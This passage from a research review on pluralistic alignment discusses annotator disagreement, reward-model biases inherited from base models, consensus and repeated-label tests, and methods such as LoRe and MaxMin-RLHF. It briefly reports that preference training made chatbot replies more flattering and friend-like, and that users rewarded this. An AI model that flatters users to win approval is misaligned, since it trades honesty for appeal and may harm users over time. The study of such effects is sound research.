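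When comparing first replies, participants chose the personal version 31.8% of the time, the pooled version 28.5%, the original 22.0% and the model with the description 17.7%. After full conversations, they rated the personal version 5.8 points above the original on a 100-point scale and the pooled version 4.3 points above it, so pooled data gave about three quarters of the benefit. This is some of the best evidence for pooling because it comes from real people judging models trained on their own choices.

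The pooled version had learned mainly about length and style, not values. Its first replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original, and each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would choose a reply by 1.57. At that rate, the extra 49 characters would raise the odds by a factor of about 1.25, compared with the pooled version's total advantage of 1.31 in first choices. Training also made replies more specific, more flattering and more like a friend's, and participants rated all three qualities more highly even when length was the same. People do seem to share some tastes, but a liking for flattery is not the kind of shared core people hope to find, and Kirk and colleagues warn that flattery and simulated friendship may be bad for users in the long run.

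The small benefit of personal training doesn't prove that people are alike. The median PRISM participant made only 19 comparisons, which is very little data for learning anyone's values. The experiment with the traditional judge also showed that the candidates covered a narrow range, so some participants may never have had a chance to express what sets them apart.

In PRISM-X, participants both rated and ranked the four models after each conversation, and the two methods agreed on the favorite only 69% of the time. If people contradict themselves this often within minutes, some of the apparent disagreement between annotators must be individual inconsistency. Participants' general wishes were much steadier, and after two years 92% still agreed with their own earlier description of how a chatbot should behave.

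### Reward models and disputed pairs

The standard method treats dissenting choices as errors. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) questioned this in *Diverging Preferences*, using the individual choices behind two datasets whose creators had previously released only combined labels. Four annotators had judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses in MultiPref, and three to five had judged each of about 12,000 in HelpSteer2. The researchers called a pair disputed if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. They found that 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were disputed. The published version of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with the most disagreement, which also made the annotators look more unanimous than they were.

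The researchers then read samples of disputed pairs and judged what had caused the disagreement. A pair could have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| How long the answer should be | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several reasonable interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in a poem or joke | 14% | 22% |
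| How technical the answer should be | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not mistakes, though they inferred the causes from the responses and did not ask the annotators. The frequency of disputed pairs doesn't establish this by itself. If all annotators agreed on the better response but each picked it only 88% of the time, four of them would still split on about 40% of pairs. Annotators strongly preferred opposite responses in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, which is better evidence because such disagreements are harder to attribute to carelessness.

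If the table is roughly right, ordinary preference data contain little moral conflict. People mostly disagree about length and layout, and moral questions come up mainly when a model refuses a request. Pooling these preferences may therefore do little harm, since a user who gets a bulleted list instead of a paragraph has not lost much. But a reward model also can't learn much from such data about which values people share.

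To see how reward models handle disputed pairs, the researchers trained several and compared the scores they gave the two responses. The clearest figures come from a model that predicts annotators' five-point ratings in HelpSteer2. Its two scores differed by an average of 1.57 points on pairs where nobody rejected the majority's choice, 1.22 on disputed pairs, and 1.34 on pairs where annotators had strong opposite preferences. The gap was therefore nearly as large when annotators were sharply divided as when they agreed. The scores also differed by 0.86 on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. Skywork-Reward, a much larger model, predicted that its preferred response would win 84% of the time on agreed pairs in MultiPref and 76% of the time on ties.

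This is partly because developers often train on the majority's choice, which gives a three-to-one split and a unanimous vote the same label. But models trained on every individual choice still did not separate disputed pairs from agreed ones. Their predictions became less decisive on all pairs, falling from 79% to 67% on agreed pairs in MultiPref.

### Whose opinions reward models match

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven open reward models score every possible answer to questions from American opinion surveys and from PRISM. Elle converted the scores into percentages with the exponential formula from the Bradley–Terry model, then measured how closely the percentages matched the answers of different groups, on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match).

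The overall match depended mostly on the reward model. On PRISM, it ranged from 0.930 for Pythia 7B, the best of the seven, to 0.732 for Beaver, the worst. The differences between demographic groups were smaller but similar from model to model. When Elle ranked 60 American groups by how well each model matched them, the rankings for any two models had an average correlation of 0.67. The models tended to match Southerners and people with less formal education best, and people with incomes under $30,000 also ranked high. Adding a description of a group to the prompt did not reliably bring the scores closer to that group's opinions.

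The measure can give a reward model a worse match for strongly preferring the majority's answer than for having no preference. Suppose that the public splits 60–40 on a yes-or-no question. A reward model that scores both answers equally gets a match of 0.90. One that scores the majority's answer three points higher gets only 0.65, because its scores convert to a 95–5 split. Some of the difference between the seven models may therefore come from how widely their scores vary.

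The same problem could help explain why certain groups seem better represented than others. A model that splits 50–50 will match a group that splits 55–45 at 0.95, but a group that splits 90–10 at only 0.60. If poorer and less educated Americans disagree more among themselves, they would seem better represented by any model whose scores are close together, even one that had learned nothing about their opinions. To rule this out, researchers would have to check which answer each model ranks first, as well as how close the percentages are.

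### Values inherited from the base model

Developers usually build a reward model by taking an existing language model, called the base model, and training it further on preference comparisons. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that some of the base model's leanings survive this training. A reward model therefore reflects more than its annotators' preferences, which helps explain why the choice of model matters so much.

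One study tested ten leading reward models, some based on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. It gave each model 54 variations on questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score of every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. Words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "skills", ranked higher in the Llama group, while words associated with communion, such as "love" and "friends", ranked higher in the Gemma group. The difference was medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. In an earlier study of two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the top-scoring answer was "Love" for the one based on Gemma and "Freedom" for the one based on Llama.

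Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the language models before any reward training. Since training makes high-reward answers more likely, they could compare the probabilities two models give an answer to calculate the reward that would turn one model into the other. The reward that would turn Gemma into Llama was highest for "Freedom" and, apart from a formatting symbol, lowest for "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairs of Gemma and Llama models they compared, which covered many sizes.

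They also trained reward models from both bases on the same comparisons, with the same settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. In other runs, the two became close only after roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. A reward model trained from a third base, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from both after that many. A pair of reward models from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team had used a method designed to preserve more of the base model.

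One-word answers are very different from ordinary chatbot replies, and the study doesn't establish how much the difference between the models matters to users. But the controlled experiment rules out the annotators as the source of that difference, because both models learned from the same annotators. The number of comparisons needed to make Gemma and Llama agree on just these two kinds of values is also large by the standards of public datasets that record who chose what. PRISM has 27,172 comparisons, about a quarter of the number that seemed necessary.

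### A fourth reading of a pooled score

Whether a pooled score reflects a shared core, a shared structure with different weights or an averaged artifact, it comes from the preferences of the people it is supposed to represent. Evidence from datasets and trained models raises the possibility that it comes mostly from something else. A warm reply may outscore a brisk one because a few prolific annotators liked warmth, because every brisk candidate was badly written, or because the base model already favored words like "love" and "friends". In the last case, the score might be the same even if the annotators had never compared a warm reply with a brisk one.

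Reward models can agree with each other and still have this problem. Two developers may recruit different annotators and still get similar scores if they sample candidate answers from similar language models and build on the same base model. More data may not help either, because the same family of language models often supplies both the candidates and the base. Suppose that Llama writes the candidates and almost never produces a traditional answer. Annotators then have little chance to judge such answers, so the reward model's scores for them will depend largely on what it inherited from its base. If that base is also Llama, the scores will depend on the same model that left those answers out. A million more comparisons of the same kind would make the reward model more confident about secular answers but barely change its scores for traditional ones.

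## Tests that tell a shared ranking from an average

Suppose annotators compare two replies to each of many prompts, and for each prompt they choose the same reply 80% of the time. They may all share one ranking but choose the reply they rank lower by mistake 20% of the time. Or they may form two groups, one four times as large as the other, that have opposite rankings and always follow them. Researchers can tell these cases apart, but usually only with information that pooled data leave out.

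### The data each test needs

| Test | What researchers do | Data they need |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural consensus analysis | Infer from who agrees with whom whether one set of answers underlies everyone's choices | Annotators' identities, and many people judging the same pairs |
| Repeated labels | Ask people the same question again later | Annotators' identities and repeated questions |
| Distributional preference learning | Predict a range of scores for each response | Pooled choices |
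| Low-rank reward models | Predict each person's choices from a few common scoring functions | Annotators' identities, and several choices per person |
| Cross-group prediction | Train a model on one group and test it on another | Each annotator's group |

Most preference datasets can't support all of these tests. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, note that in the most widely used ones, the same person rarely rates the same output twice. Cost is one likely reason. A developer who can afford 100,000 choices can cover 100,000 pairs once or 10,000 pairs ten times, and the standard training method gains little from a tenth judgment of the same pair. That method also doesn't require developers to know who made each choice. Some developers collect several judgments per pair but publish only the combined label. Community Alignment, the dataset from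 Zhang and colleagues, is an exception, with at least ten people judging some of its prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers could learn a good deal by repeating even a small subset of questions.

### Cultural consensus analysis

Anthropologists have a similar problem when their informants disagree and they don't know the right answers. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, showed how to estimate both the answers and how well each informant knows them. Their method assumes that one set of answers applies to everyone, that people answer independently, and that each person's chance of knowing the answer is the same for every question.

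On a question with two possible answers, person i knows the shared answer with probability d_i and otherwise flips a coin. Two people both know the answer with probability d_i × d_j, in which case they match. If either of them is guessing, they match half the time. So

P(match) = d_i d_j + (1 − d_i d_j)/2 = (1 + d_i d_j)/2

Researchers can observe how often two people match, and doubling that fraction and subtracting 1 gives d_i d_j. With three people, there are three such products and three unknowns, so

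d_1² = (d_1 d_2) × (d_1 d_3) / (d_2 d_3)

Romney and colleagues tried the method on students who had answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. Among three of the students, the first and second gave the same answer to 27 questions, the first and third to 25, and the second and third to 34. The products of their d values are therefore 0.35, 0.25 and 0.70, which makes the d values themselves 0.35, 0.99 and 0.71. Marking the students against the correct answers and adjusting for lucky guesses gives 0.35, 0.80 and 0.80. The estimates are fairly close to these scores, considering that they come only from how often three people agreed.

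With more people, there are more products than unknowns. The full sample of 41 students gave 820 pairs. The researchers put the products in a table with a row and a column for each student, then used factor analysis to find the list of d values that best reproduced it. This list is the first factor, and later factors describe any remaining patterns of agreement. The d values correlated at 0.93 with the students' real scores. The researchers recovered 39 of the 40 answers by giving more weight to students with higher d values. The exception was a question about the star of the film *Spartacus*, which most students got wrong, because the method finds what people agree on, whether or not it is true.

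Researchers usually accept that a group shares one set of answers if the first factor is several times as large as the second and no d value is negative. Romney and colleagues reanalyzed interviews in which Guatemalans had classified 27 diseases. On whether each disease was contagious, the first factor accounted for 69% of the variance and the second for 8%, and the average d was 0.82. On whether it needed a hot or cold remedy, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 informants had negative d values. Even the other 12 did not share a set of answers. The informants had no agreed way of applying the hot–cold system, though anthropologists could easily have described it as a common belief in this town.

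Romney and colleagues designed the method to study knowledge and say that preferences need other kinds of models. Researchers can still use the method to check whether annotators choose as if they shared one set of right answers.

### Three ways to get an 80–20 split

If everyone shares a ranking and chooses carelessly, each annotator has a d of 0.6, because 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8. Any two annotators agree (1 + 0.36)/2 = 68% of the time. With two camps, annotators always agree with members of their own camp and never with the others, but the average agreement between pairs in a large group is again 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. In a third possible case, everyone has firm preferences but a different fifth of the annotators dissents on each prompt.

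| | One ranking, careless choices | Two fixed camps | Different dissenters on each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between people | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Agreement within a particular pair of people | 68% | 100% or 0% | 68% |
| Same person gives the same answer again | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Estimated d | 0.6 for everyone | 1 for the majority, −1 for the minority | 0.6 for everyone |

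The first factor dominates in all three cases. It fits the two-camp case best, because values of 1 and −1 reproduce every match exactly. A researcher who checked only the first factor would conclude that consensus is strongest in that case, even though a fifth of the annotators reject every majority choice.

A clearly negative d means that a person consistently disagrees with the majority, either sincerely or because they misunderstood the task. Carelessness alone can only lower d to zero, since someone who always guesses still matches other people half the time. A developer who removes annotators for disagreeing too often, for quality control, may therefore be removing the evidence that a minority has different preferences.

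Real camps probably agree on most questions, which makes them harder to detect. Suppose two camps agree on 70% of prompts and disagree on the other 30%. Members of different camps then match 70% of the time, which gives a product of 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, so no product is negative. The first factor is about five times as large as the second, much as it was for the students' general knowledge, and every d value is positive, so the data would pass both of the usual criteria. The d values are about 0.99 for the majority and 0.5 for the minority, who would look like people who know half of the right answers. Analyzing each kind of prompt separately would help, because the disagreement would then be concentrated in some of the analyses.

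The criteria can also reject a group that does share a ranking. Romney and colleagues doubt that their assumptions hold when the average correlation between people's answers is much below 0.3. For two-way choices, this correlation is roughly the square of the average d. If carelessness alone produced a 70–30 split, d would be 0.4 and the correlation only 0.16.

### Asking the same person twice

Consensus analysis can't separate the first case in the table from the third, because people's answers match equally often in both. Asking the same people the same questions again can separate them. If people share a ranking and choose carelessly, they should repeat their own answers no more often than they match one another's. If they repeat their own answers much more often, they have stable differences.

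Romney and colleagues cite an early example from the anthropologist Boster, who asked Aguaruna people in Peru to name the varieties of manioc growing in gardens. Those who agreed most with others were also the most consistent when he asked again. We should expect this if people share a set of answers that some know better than others, because those who know less have to guess more. If they were split into two camps with firm but different answers, everyone would be equally consistent, however much they agreed with the group.

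For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to compare the same pairs of chatbot answers again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and the other 32% may include comparisons where people changed to "about the same" rather than to the other answer. But the result suggests that a good part of the apparent disagreement between people in preference data is individuals being inconsistent with themselves. The study can't measure how much, because participants judged answers to their own questions and nobody else judged the same pairs.

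*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports how consistently annotators agreed with themselves and with each other, though they judged how similar two responses were, not which was better. When annotators saw a pair again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one on a five-point scale. Agreement between annotators was only 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These results suggest stable disagreement, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because coming within one point on a five-point scale is an easy standard to meet.

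Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in two existing datasets. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which someone rated the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that people had no real preference in 57% of these cases and had made one up on the spot in another 32%. These percentages cover only the inconsistent ratings, so they don't measure how often people are inconsistent.

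In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, the researchers compared each person's ratings of prompts that meant the same thing. In about 17% of these comparisons, the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in more technical language. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, so inconsistency was not just random noise around a common average. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that unreliable annotators make the data more permissive. The pattern may partly be an effect of the scale, though, because anyone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will also be very consistent.

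Repeating a question can't reveal whether people understand it differently, because someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will still answer consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews and tests of measurement invariance to detect these differences. People may also remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make their preferences look more stable than they are.

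### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues developed a test that works on pooled data. In distributional preference learning, the model predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. In one version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the probability that response a beats response b is

Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value.

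The model can estimate σ from data that doesn't identify who made each choice, because a response that divides people has an unusual record of wins and losses. Suppose a response has a mean score two points above its opponent's, and the opponent has a σ of 0.5. If the response's own σ is also 0.5, it wins 99.8% of the time. If its σ is 3, it wins only 74% of the time. With a σ of 3, it also beats responses with much higher means more often than it would with a σ of 0.5.

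To summarize a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average σ²)

The formula for r² has the same form as the one for the between-country share, with responses in place of countries. If the mean scores have a variance of 4 and the average σ² is 1, r² is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, so hidden context accounts for the remaining 20% of the variation.

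They tested the measure on Anthropic's 2022 dataset, in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. Mixing the two sets creates conflicting preferences, and the model's input doesn't include which criterion each annotator used.

| Training data | r², bell-curve version | r², version with a fixed list of possible scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
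| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² was lowest for the mixture, so the method detected the conflict. But an r² of 0.53 could come from a single purpose or a mixture, depending on the version. Developers can therefore use r² to compare datasets, but can't treat any one value as proof of agreement.

The method can also show which responses the two sets of instructions conflict over. The researchers collected pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, and checked how often the model scored the harmful response above the safe one. The fixed-list version, trained on mixed data, did so 32% of the time when they compared mean scores, but only 13% of the time when they compared scores near the bottom of each range. It was just as accurate at judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts with the second comparison.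 So the harmful responses tended to have wide ranges, as expected if one set of instructions favored them and the other did not.

The main limitation of r² is that carelessness, mixed instructions and conflicting values all lower it. It would be the same for the careless group and the two camps, because their pooled data are identical. r² is lower for harmlessness than for helpfulness, which could mean that people disagree more about harm, or only that harm is harder to judge. A low r² is a good reason to collect repeated labels, but it can't replace them.

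### A few reward functions with personal weights

If people share values but weigh them differently, it should be possible to predict anyone's choices from a few common scoring functions and a set of personal weights. Low-rank reward models are built on this idea. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, calculate person i's score for a response y as

r_i(y) = w_i1 R_1(y) + w_i2 R_2(y) + … + w_iB R_B(y)

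The functions R_1 to R_B are the same for everyone, and each person has their own weights on them, which are never negative and add up to 1. Training finds the functions and weights together from records of who chose what. For a new person, the developer keeps the functions fixed and estimates only the weights, which takes far fewer choices than training a separate reward model. Bose and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 functions and picked the number that best predicted held-out choices.

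They compared this approach with a single reward model for everyone. In each dataset, they learned the functions from half of the people. They also tested the functions on the other half, after estimating weights from a few of those people's choices.

| Dataset | Choices predicted by a single reward model | Choices predicted by LoRe |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, 1,286 people | 62.5% | 71.0% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts, 40 people | 63.7% | 66.5% |
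| Simulated users, very different from one another | 86.4% | 93.8% |
| Simulated users, fairly similar | 93.2% | 96.0% |

The benefit shrinks as the simulated users become more alike, so its size can serve as a rough measure of how much people differ. The simulation can't test whether real people fit the model, because the researchers created the users by mixing the scores of ten existing reward models, which guaranteed low-rank structure. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), which tests a similar approach, also uses reward models instead of people in some of its experiments.

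PRISM provides better evidence of shared structure. With only about four examples of each person's preferences to learn from, LoRe was 71.0% accurate both for people whose choices had shaped the functions and for new people. A rival method reached 70.8% on the first group but only 59.0% on the second. So the functions LoRe learned from one half of the participants seem to describe the other half equally well. The improvement for the Reddit annotators was much smaller, perhaps because people differ less about what makes a good summary.

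A low-rank model can succeed even if people don't share values. If two camps ranked responses in opposite orders and one camp made 80% of the choices, a single reward model would predict 80% of choices. A low-rank model could predict all of them by using one function for each camp, with each person putting all their weight on their own camp's function. To distinguish this from people sharing values but weighting them differently, researchers have to look at the functions and weights as well as the accuracy. People probably have values in common if most of them put some weight on every function, and probably don't if the weights cluster at the extremes and the functions rank responses in opposite orders.

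One set of weights per person may also be too simple. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) reports that the kinds of preferences people have vary considerably by topic, for example between computer science and the arts. The same person may want a detailed programming answer and a short poem.

Repeated labels would make these accuracy figures easier to interpret, because people's inconsistency limits how accurately any model can predict their choices. If people repeat a two-way choice 68% of the time, a perfect model of each person could predict at most 80% of their choices, so an accuracy of 71% would be only 9 points below the limit. If people repeated their choices 95% of the time, the limit would be about 97%, and a model with 71% accuracy would be missing most of what distinguishes individuals.

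### Predicting one group from another

Researchers can also train a reward model on one group's choices and test how well it predicts another's. Suppose a model trained on Americans' choices predicts 70% of new American annotators' choices but only 60% of Indian annotators' choices. The Indians may have different preferences from the Americans, or they may be less consistent or disagree more among themselves. To find out, researchers can train a second model on the same number of Indian choices. If it predicts 70% of new Indian annotators' choices, the two groups probably have different preferences. If it also predicts only 60%, inconsistency or disagreement among the Indians is more likely.

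A model can predict choices well across groups even when individuals within them disagree. If both countries had the same two camps in the same proportions, a model trained in either would predict 80% of choices in both. Researchers therefore need to combine this test with repeated labels or consensus analysis within each group. They also need to compare the model with its version before any preference training, since some of its success may come from the base model.

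*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) ranks chatbots separately for different groups in the HUMAINE project. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) measures how likely two groups are to prefer opposite models. Small samples can exaggerate such differences. In the second paper's HUMAINE data, the smallest ethnic group cast 1,392 votes on 15 models, or about 13 for each possible pair, so some opposite majorities would arise by chance.

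*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) comes closer to the full test. The researchers collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, trained language models separately on different social groups' preferences, and found that the models behaved differently. This shows that the choice of group can affect the trained system, but it doesn't show how well one group's data would predict another group's choices.

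*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how well two general-purpose reward models predicted the choices of PRISM participants from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. The researchers then trained each model further on one country's choices at a time and tested it on other people from the same country. Average accuracy rose from 58.6% to 62.1% for the weaker model, from OpenAssistant, but only from 62.6% to 62.9% for the stronger one, from the Tülu 3 project.

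The second result suggests that a good general model already captures most of what it could learn from a country's data. But the samples were small. Some countries may have had little more than 20 participants, and the researchers set aside 15% for testing, so a country's test set could have held only three or four people. The results for Mexico also differed between models, with local data adding nine points to one model's accuracy and less than one to the other's.

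The weaker model's improvement is also hard to interpret, because the model may have learned about national preferences or just adapted to PRISM's prompts and style of conversation. Training it on the same number of Chilean choices and testing it on Mexican ones would help separate these explanations. If Chilean data helped as much as Mexican data, the improvement would have little to do with nationality.

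## Options for building reward models from diverse annotators

If these tests reveal stable, conflicting preferences among annotators, the developer still has to decide how the trained system should handle the conflict and how to build a reward model that leads to that behavior.

### Three ways to respond to disagreement

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three kinds of pluralism:

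- **Overton pluralism**: the system presents every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- **Steerable pluralism**: the system answers from one perspective that someone has specified, such as a culture, a school of thought or a value.
- **Distributional pluralism**: the system gives each answer as often as the members of some population would.

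These goals can conflict. Suppose 70% of users want a warm reply and 30% want a brisk one, and nothing in the prompt reveals who wants which. If the system always gives the warm reply, 70% of users get what they want. If it copies the population and gives the warm reply 70% of the time, only 58% of users do (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A system that users can steer could satisfy everyone if they say what they want. An Overton-pluralistic system could offer both replies, but a panicking user would then have twice as much to read.

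Distributional pluralism therefore seems better suited to simulating a population than to advising its members. Sorensen and colleagues suggest using it for tasks such as trying out survey questions, and warn that the system would also repeat harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a small language model on the percentages of Americans who gave each answer in opinion surveys. On questions it wasn't trained on, the average distance between the model's answers and the public's was 0.13, down from 0.22 before training. But a version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its creative ability.

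Overton pluralism suits contested questions, but somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and giving a fringe view the same space as a well-supported one creates a false balance. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) proposes measuring coverage, the fraction of people's views that the system presents, and validity, the fraction of the presented views that people actually hold. If people hold four views and the system presents five, three of which people hold, coverage is 75% and validity is 60%. A system could raise its coverage by inventing more views, but its validity would fall. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to present several views, whereas an earlier system needed a separate model for each community and another to merge their answers.

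### One reward model with better data

The smallest change a developer can make is to keep a single reward model and improve the data. This means recruiting annotators who resemble the users, offering them varied candidate responses, and keeping dissenting judgments. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that without varied responses, training may not pick up a preference at all. The approach assumes that people mostly agree, or that they disagree mainly about matters like length, where a compromise does little harm.

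How developers handle disagreement among annotators can change a system considerably, even if they build only one model. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had American and German participants each rate five responses, mostly to prompts about gender, from a model that lacked safety training. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the 1,761 responses that had at least two raters. The researchers then used direct preference optimization to train seven language models on the toxicity ratings, handling the disagreements in five different ways.

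| Treatment of conflicting ratings | Average reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each response | 0.229 |
| Use the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only responses with unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is information rather than noise. The last row is weak evidence for this, because discarding every disputed response left only about 15% of the responses for training. Comparing averaging with using one person's rating is fairer, because both keep one rating per response, and averaging did much better. But averaging also erases disagreement, and it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. So the experiment is a good reason for developers not to throw away dissenting ratings, but it doesn't show that a system has to represent disagreement.

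The rating scale mattered too. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for a three-point scale and 0.198 for a simple agree or disagree. Some of this difference may come from the amount of data, because the agree-or-disagree version left out neutral ratings. Finer scales also record how strongly people feel, which the Borda count ignores. But they bring back differences in how people use a scale, which cancel out when annotators compare two responses.

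The main objection to a single reward model is that one score can't rank two replies in both orders, however good the data is. If some users want warmth and others want briskness, better sampling will only measure the split more accurately. However, the score depends on the prompt as well as the response, so if a user writes "keep it short", the reward model can score the brisk reply higher without knowing anything else about them. This works for preferences that people can easily put into words. There is also some evidence that personalization adds fairly little to a pooled model. In PRISM-X, the pooled model delivered about three quarters of the benefit of the personal one, though mostly by learning about length and style.

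### Protecting the worst-served group

Developers can also change how they combine conflicting preferences. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses an egalitarian rule from social choice theory, which is to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. The method assumes that annotators fall into a few groups whose members have similar preferences.

Developers usually don't know the groups in advance, so the method infers them from records of who chose what. It starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's choices. It then retrains each reward model on its own annotators' choices and repeats both steps until the assignments settle. Finally, the developer trains one language model to maximize

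(lowest average reward of any group) − λ × (distance from the original model)

where λ sets how strongly the training discourages departures from the original model. At each step, the training finds the group whose reward is currently lowest and adjusts the language model in that group's favor.

Chakraborty and colleagues also proved a limit on what ordinary RLHF can do for a distinctive group. They define the alignment gap as the reward that a group loses by using the common system instead of one trained for that group alone. If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, then

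alignment gap ≥ c × ε × (1 − s)

where s is the group's share of the annotators, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and c depends on the features and the training settings. With two groups, the lower limit for one that makes up 10% of annotators is nine times the limit for the other 90%.

MaxMin-RLHF presents an impossibility result for training with a single reward, but its own method also produces one system for everybody. If two groups want opposite things, no single system can be ideal for both, so the method can only change how much each group loses.

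In experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues, GPT-4 simulated annotators from two groups with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted about 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times as large, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

| Training method | Win rate by the majority's preferences | Win rate by the minority's preferences |
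|---|---|---|
| Single reward model, groups equally large | 56% | 52% |
| Single reward model, majority ten times as large | 55% | 45% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 58% | 60% |

MaxMin-RLHF helped the minority a good deal and apparently didn't hurt the majority. But the test used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little. In another of the paper's experiments, the preferences barely conflicted. The majority wanted positive movie reviews and didn't care about length, while the minority wanted short reviews and didn't care about tone, so a short, positive review suits both groups.

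Protecting a minority lowers average utility much more when preferences are opposed. Suppose 90% of users value a warm reply at 1 and a brisk one at 0, and the other 10% value them the other way around. A system that always gives the warm reply has an average utility of 0.9. The MaxMin rule gives each reply half the time, so the average falls to 0.5, the same for both groups. The result would be the same if the minority were 1% of users, and critics can fairly object that a tiny group shouldn't have this much influence. An egalitarian would answer that protecting small groups is the purpose of the rule. A developer who finds the loss too large could set a minimum group size, or maximize a mixture of the average and the minimum.

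Optimizing for the worst-served group requires comparing rewards between groups, but Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so adding ten points to all of one group's scores could stop it from counting as the worst served. Developers can avoid this by measuring each group's gain over the original model. Even then, a cluster of annotators who chose at random would have nearly flat scores and gain almost nothing from any change. That cluster could count as the worst served throughout training, in which case training would give little reward for improving the system for anyone else.

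### Models for countries and groups

A developer can also train a separate model for each country or social group, on the assumption that its members are similar enough to share one. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) created about 500,000 artificial preference comparisons without asking anyone to compare responses. It sampled 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart. Language models then turned each person's answers about how people ought to live into everyday requests, each with one reply that fits the answers and one that doesn't.

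Converting the survey answers into generated replies preserved much of the difference between countries. A simple classifier identified which of five countries a respondent came from 89% of the time using the original answers and 78% of the time using the generated replies, compared with 20% by chance.

Agarwal and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B separately on data from five countries and compared the results with GLOBE, an older survey of middle managers that scores societies on nine cultural dimensions. The average error fell in every country, from 16% for Japan to 28% for India. Evaluators in three of the countries compared replies without knowing which model had produced them. The table gives the probability that they picked the model trained on their own country's data.

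| Rival model | India | Brazil | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Llama | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Llama trained on Community Alignment | 0.62 | 0.52 | – |

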